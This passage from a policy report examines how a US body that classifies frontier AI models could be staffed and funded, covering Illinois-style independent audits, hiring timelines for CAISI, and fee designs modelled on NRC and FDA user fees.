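California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies even more on the developer. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it and the similar New York law generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither law requires an annual independent audit. Self-assessment takes very few government staff, but it lets the developer decide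 how dangerous its model is.

### Private auditors

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. These developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results (summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

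An annual audit of this kind doesn't classify models. The developer writes the safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law. Several new models could come out between audits. The Illinois law may still help a future classifying body, because it will create firms that know how to examine a developer's records.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have auditors also judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, weighing the model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks. CAISI would license the auditors, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings, refer possible violations to the attorney general, and suspend or remove auditors when necessary. But developers would set their own risk thresholds, and Transformer notes that the draft would not force them to follow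 an auditor's recommendations. The draft would also replace state laws on model development with federal ones, which could cancel the Illinois audits before they start.

If private firms did the testing, the 55 testers in the formula would move from the public payroll to the auditors'. If four auditing firms each kept ten people to build tests, the public and private staff together would come to about 162, more than the 153 the government needs to do everything itself. Private auditing therefore doesn't solve the field's shortage of qualified people, although private firms can pay more than the civil service.

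Auditors may also be lenient with the developers who choose and pay them, to keep their business. The supervising agency could assign auditors itself, rotate them and repeat some of their tests. It would need its own experts to notice a bad audit, so the table still includes 40 test builders for the agency.

Embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the developers, could take over much of the inspection but little of the testing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see models during training and notice problems that a test just before release would miss. Two at each of the eight developers would make 16, close to the 18 inspectors in the formula. However, the pledge covers only two of the eight, and because it is voluntary, a company could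 end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Reactor owners cannot remove the NRC's resident inspectors, who have a similar job.

A mixed design looks most practical. The government could run the cyber and weapons tests, which depend on classified knowledge, and leave the other two domains to licensed auditors. With 60 test builders, this would take about 110 technical staff and cost $43 million before computing and contracts. It would be cheaper than having the government test everything, and government staff would keep up their testing skills.

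### Could AI tools do some of the work?

AI tools can already write test code, grade answers and sort transcripts. This could save a lot of time because, according to IFP, finding out why a model succeeded or failed can mean going through hundreds of pages of its reasoning. If AI tools halved the person-weeks per domain, the body would need 125 technical staff instead of 153. If they also halved the number of test builders, it would need 85.

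Some tasks would be hard to automate. An official has to sign a binding decision and defend it on appeal, and someone has to visit the developer and interview its engineers. The best tool for reading transcripts may be a model from the company under review or its main competitor. An agency that used one developer's model to grade a rival's would give the rival an obvious reason to challenge the result.

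Developers also use AI tools, and may release models faster because of them. If the tools halved testing time but releases rose from 20 to 33 a year, the body would still need 143 technical staff. Longer tests could cancel out the remaining reduction in staff. Setting a small budget now in the expectation that AI will make up the difference would be unwise. If the agency had more testers than it needed, it could easily assign them to new tests.

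### How long would hiring take?

UK AISI grew from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to about 100 two years later, a net gain of about 35 a year. At that rate it could reach 153 in another year and a half. CAISI has perhaps 25 technical staff, and at the same rate it would need nearly four years to reach 153 and more than five to reach 210.

CAISI would have to hire more than 128 people to grow from 25 to 153 staff in four years, because some would leave. It would have to hire about 54 a year if staff stayed four years on average, and about 77 if they stayed two.

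The bills in Congress would make this harder by authorising the centre for only a few years. The section of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that establishes CAISI would expire three years after enactment, before the centre could reach 153 technical staff at UK AISI's pace. The AI Security and Innovation Act would last five years, and Lieu's bill six. Congress often renews such laws, but an engineer deciding whether to leave a private job can't count on renewal.

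The AI Security and Innovation Act would also let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, which is just under $300,000. Fifteen experts are a tenth of the technical staff a classifying body would need, and the maximum pay is still less than the lowest salary Anthropic has advertised for a red-team engineer in San Francisco. The Obernolte and Trahan draft has the same pay ceiling but no limit on the number of experts, so it would help more.

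A government could start sooner by classifying models in one domain. By the formula, a body that covered only cyber, with 20 test builders and the full inspection programme, would need 52 technical staff. UK AISI already has more than that, and CAISI could reach that number in about nine months if it hired at the British pace. Such a body would cost about $20 million a year before computing and contracts, the same amount that the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise for a centre without regulatory powers.

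## Should developers pay for such a body through fees?

Developers could easily afford to pay for a body that classified their models. If eight of them split IFP's $84 million budget for a fully equipped CAISI equally, each would pay $10.5 million a year, less than OpenAI took in every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. Designing the fee is harder, because it has to be affordable for small companies, cover models nobody sells, and avoid giving a few payers leverage over the body that judges them. The NRC and the FDA have both relied on fees for decades but collect them in quite different ways.

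### How the NRC bills reactor owners

Congress sets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and the agency then has to recover most of it from the companies it regulates. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) starts from the enacted $971.5 million and subtracts $152.6 million for excluded activities, which leaves $818.9 million to recover. Taxpayers cover the exclusions. Many of these are for work that does little for the companies that pay the fees, such as homeland security, international work and support for states that regulate radioactive materials themselves. Others are discounts for universities and small firms.

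The agency first charges companies by the hour when its staff review their applications or inspect their plants, at a rate of $337 in fiscal 2026. The NRC sets that rate by dividing $788.9 million of pay and overheads by the 2.34 million hours its staff can spend directly on such work. It expected to collect $188.2 million this way, or 23 per cent of the total. The rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because the agency had lost staff and had to spread its overheads over fewer hours.

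Annual fees bring in the remaining $630.6 million. For power reactors, the NRC takes $682.4 million of costs, subtracts the $158.6 million it expects in service fees and makes small adjustments. It then divides the resulting $527.6 million among 95 reactors, or $5.554 million each. Another $325,000 for spent fuel and decommissioning brings the annual fee to $5.879 million per reactor. Each owner's fee depends on how many others pay. The Palisades plant in Michigan started paying again that year, and without it the fee for each of the other 94 reactors would have been about $59,000 higher.

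The law limits the annual reactor fee, "to the maximum extent practicable", to the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, which the NRC puts at $6.688 million. The actual fee is well below that. Since August 2026 the NRC has also had fixed caps on service fees for applications that need a final safety evaluation. The caps should make costs more predictable and put pressure on the agency to work efficiently. But the NRC must still recover its budget, so if a review costs more than its cap, other licensees will probably pay the difference through their annual fees.

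### How the FDA pools drug fees

The FDA sets a yearly target for fee revenue, which was $1,478.7 million in fiscal 2025. It aims to collect 20 per cent from applications and 80 per cent from yearly fees on marketed products. According to the FDA, the fee that year was $4.31 million for an application with clinical data, half that for one without clinical data, and $403,889 for each marketed product.

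The yearly product charges make the FDA's income steadier. In fiscal 2024, application fees were 25 per cent below their estimate, but product charges were 6 per cent above theirs, so the total was almost exactly on target.

The FDA pools the fees companies pay and can spend them on any permitted part of drug review. Fees covered 77 per cent of the programme's costs in fiscal 2025, up from 7 per cent in 1993. Yet the FDA gains little by approving any particular drug. The company pays its application fee on submission, whatever the decision. The FDA also divides a fixed revenue target among the products, so each new product lowers the charge on the others instead of raising total revenue.

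The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* describes two adjustments that protect the programme from sudden changes. If forecasts show a sustained rise in submissions, the FDA raises its target to pay for more reviewers. This added $23.9 million in fiscal 2024 but only $1.5 million in fiscal 2025. The agency also keeps a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks of operating costs, raising fees if the reserve falls below that range and lowering them if it rises above. At the end of fiscal 2025, the reserve covered about 11.5 weeks.

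### Keeping public money in the programme

The FDA may collect and spend drug fees only if it meets three legal conditions each year. The FDA reports these results for fiscal 2025:

| Condition | Required | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's whole appropriation for salaries and expenses at least matches its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation | $1,593.7m | $3,522.2m |
| Congress specifies the fee total in an appropriation act | A stated amount | $1,422.1m, plus anything collected above it |
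| Public money spent on drug review at least matches its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation | $287.6m | $399.0m |

The first and third conditions stop Congress from replacing existing public money with fees, but they don't require public money to grow with the programme. Fees have funded nearly all of its growth, and the FDA could have spent $111 million less public money on drug review in fiscal 2025 without breaking the third condition. A similar rule would do little for CAISI because its appropriation is small. A law requiring taxpayers to cover a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a quarter, would protect a new body better.

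The second condition keeps Congress in control of the fees, though they can still rise when other funding is frozen. In fiscal 2025 a stopgap law held the stated fee total at the previous year's level but let the FDA keep any excess, and the agency collected about $36 million more, a kind of income CAISI doesn't have. Earlier appropriation acts did not cover the excess, so the FDA still holds $78.9 million from those years that it can't spend.

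### Do fees make a regulator lenient?

The best-known evidence on PDUFA and drug safety concerns the deadlines that came with the fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, modelled the timing of approvals and later safety problems for drugs approved since 1950. Between 1993 and 2004, a new drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Carpenter and colleagues found no such cluster of approvals in the four decades before PDUFA.

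In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Daniel Carpenter says that drugs approved just before a deadline were also two to three times more likely to be withdrawn later over safety concerns, and two to seven times more likely to later be given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the study and prepared a rebuttal. Carpenter gave those ratios when the study came out, before the agency had replied, and they should be read with some caution. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a few cases can change a ratio greatly. Reviewers may also have taken longest over the drugs with the most doubtful safety, and those drugs would have caused more trouble whenever the FDA approved them. But that doesn't explain why approvals dropped just after the deadline,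 so the deadlines probably did affect when reviewers decided.

The study provides less evidence about fees. It mainly compares drugs that the FDA reviewed under the same fee system, so it can't show whether taking the industry's money made reviewers more lenient. Carpenter and his co-authors argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk, Psychiatric Times reports. The cardiologist Steven Nissen, who wanted Congress to repeal PDUFA, also called for more resources without the time pressure, in HealthDay's *Drugs Approved Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later*. An AI fee law based on this advice could fund reviewers and require the agency to publish its review times, but omit the 30-day limit in the American AI Security Act.

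Drug companies have more direct influence through the talks to renew PDUFA every five years. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that the FDA and the industry needed 127 negotiating sessions to agree on the next version. Consumer groups were much less involved. At the FDA's sixth consultation meeting with outside groups, in April 2026, officials presented the proposed agreement, and attendees raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

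BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes bargaining over where companies test their drugs, although the FDA says these fee negotiations involve "no discussion of policy". Negotiators had considered a $10 million penalty for companies that ran a drug's first human trial abroad. By April, the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million fee cut for companies that ran the trial in the United States. AI developers could bargain over safety rules in the same way if Congress had to renew their fees every few years.

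### When the authority to charge runs out

The FDA's authority to collect drug fees ends on 30 September 2027. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the agency published the proposed agreement for the next five years in August 2026, and Congress will have to pass new legislation for the fees to continue. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) adds that the final version of the agreement must reach Congress by 15 January 2027.

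Congress has renewed the programme all six times it has come up, but uncertainty about renewal can still do harm. In past cycles, managers prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as the expiry date approached, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*. BIO is a trade association that helped negotiate the new agreement, so it has reason to emphasise the danger. Still, a reserve of 11.5 weeks would run out around 20 December 2027 if the fees stopped and the FDA kept spending at its usual rate.

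An AI body would be more likely than the FDA to lose staff if its authority to charge fees were about to expire, because its engineers could find other jobs more quickly than most drug reviewers. Permanent authority, like the NRC's, would avoid this. Congress could still review the body's performance every five years without putting its income at risk.

### What would each developer pay?

The table uses the assumed eight developers and twenty releases to compare four ways of raising $84 million a year.

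| Method | Charge |
|---|---|
| Equal annual fee | $10.5m per developer |
| Fee for each release | $4.2m per release |
| NRC method: hourly charges for testing, annual fee for the rest | About $1.6m per release, plus $6.5m per developer |
| Share of revenue, if only OpenAI and Anthropic paid | About 0.08 per cent: $31m from OpenAI, $53m from Anthropic |

The third row assumes 120 person-weeks of testing for each release, as in the workload formula, at 40 hours a week and the NRC's $337 an hour. Its annual fee is close to a reactor's, but a reactor owner pays much more relative to income. A reactor's annual fee is roughly 1.4 to 2.3 per cent of the wholesale value of its electricity, while $10.5 million is about 0.03 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

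The developers probably shouldn't pay the whole $84 million. The FDA notes that a user fee differs from a tax because it directly benefits the payer. Developers benefit from a decision on their own models, but not especially from briefings for officials or studies of Chinese AI. Building and running evaluations makes up about 74 per cent of the cost of IFP's four workstreams. If developers paid that share of the full budget, they would pay $62 million, or $7.7 million each, and taxpayers would pay the remaining $22 million.

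A fee for each release would encourage developers to combine several improvements into one release or describe a new model as a minor update, even though it seems fair that those who create the most work should pay the most. The FDA charged for requests to change an approved drug until Congress simplified the fees in 2017. An AI body would also do better not to charge developers for reporting modifications, since it needs to know about them.

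Basing fees on training computation would be simple if developers reported it honestly, and cloud companies' records could help verify their reports. But computation is a poor measure of the cost of testing or a company's ability to pay. If fees applied above a fixed threshold, more small developers would also have to pay them each year as computing got cheaper.

Revenue is the best guide to ability to pay, but the hardest to define, because developers account for their AI income in different ways. Basing fees on a few broad revenue bands would cause fewer disputes than charging an exact percentage. An annual fee set by revenue band, with no charge for individual decisions, seems the most workable of these methods.

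### Few payers, free models and small firms

If one of eight developers stopped paying, the others' equal shares would rise from $10.5 million to $12 million. If the government could collect only from the five large American developers, each would owe $16.8 million. The FDA collects yearly charges on thousands of products, so losing one charge hardly affects its budget. An AI regulator with so few payers could have to stop hiring if one of them sued or paid late.

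A reserve equal to ten weeks of an $84 million budget, about $16 million, would be enough to replace one developer's equal share for a year and a half. It would not replace the $53 million Anthropic would owe under the revenue method, which is another reason to limit what any one company pays. The law should also set the fee by formula and make it due whatever level the body assigns, so that a developer couldn't bargain over the fee and the level together.

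Open-weight models fit this system badly. A company may earn nothing directly from a model it gives away. Since nobody can recall the model, an annual charge would also have no end date, even if the developer went out of business. A single payment at release would be easier to collect, but it might lead some developers to keep useful models private.

Foreign developers with no American office or sales are also difficult to charge. The government could bill American cloud companies that sell access to their models, but not an anonymous user who posts a copy online. The publicly funded quarter of the budget would have to cover testing these models. Otherwise, American developers' fees would pay for testing their competitors' products.

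A $10.5 million fee would take 21 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. The FDA can waive the application fee for a small business's first drug, and it raises other companies' fees to reach its revenue target. The NRC also charges small firms less, but taxpayers cover the difference, $10.4 million in fiscal 2026. The NRC's approach suits AI better because so few developers would pay fees that each waiver under the FDA's approach would noticeably increase the others' bills.

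### Public money and donations

Appropriations, which already pay for UK AISI, avoid all these collection problems, and taxpayers could easily afford $84 million. But the funding depends on the legislature's continued interest, and CAISI's appropriation stayed flat for three years while its work grew. IFP also suggests drawing on the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund could pay for building a first set of tests, but not for permanent staff.

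Public money would have to fund the body at first, because fees work only when companies can't refuse to pay. A drug company pays the FDA because it can't sell its drug without approval. Existing law encourages federal agencies to charge identifiable recipients for services, so CAISI might be able to bill for its voluntary tests, but a developer could avoid the charge by declining the test. Until Congress gives some body the power to require testing, a fee would probably reduce the number of models the government tests.

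The EPIC Act, a bill introduced in two successive Congresses, would create another source of money, a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP sees the foundation as a way to fund fellowships and large research partnerships, and says that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work. In May 2026, IFP described the bill's passage as uncertain, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets.

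The foundation would be a poor source of money for classification, because a donor can give less the year after an unwelcome decision, while a developer still has to pay a fee set by law. Fellowships carry less risk, especially if the foundation took money for them from philanthropies rather than developers and let CAISI choose the fellows. They could bring in some of the specialists CAISI can't afford, though it would still need permanent staff to decide on a model's level.
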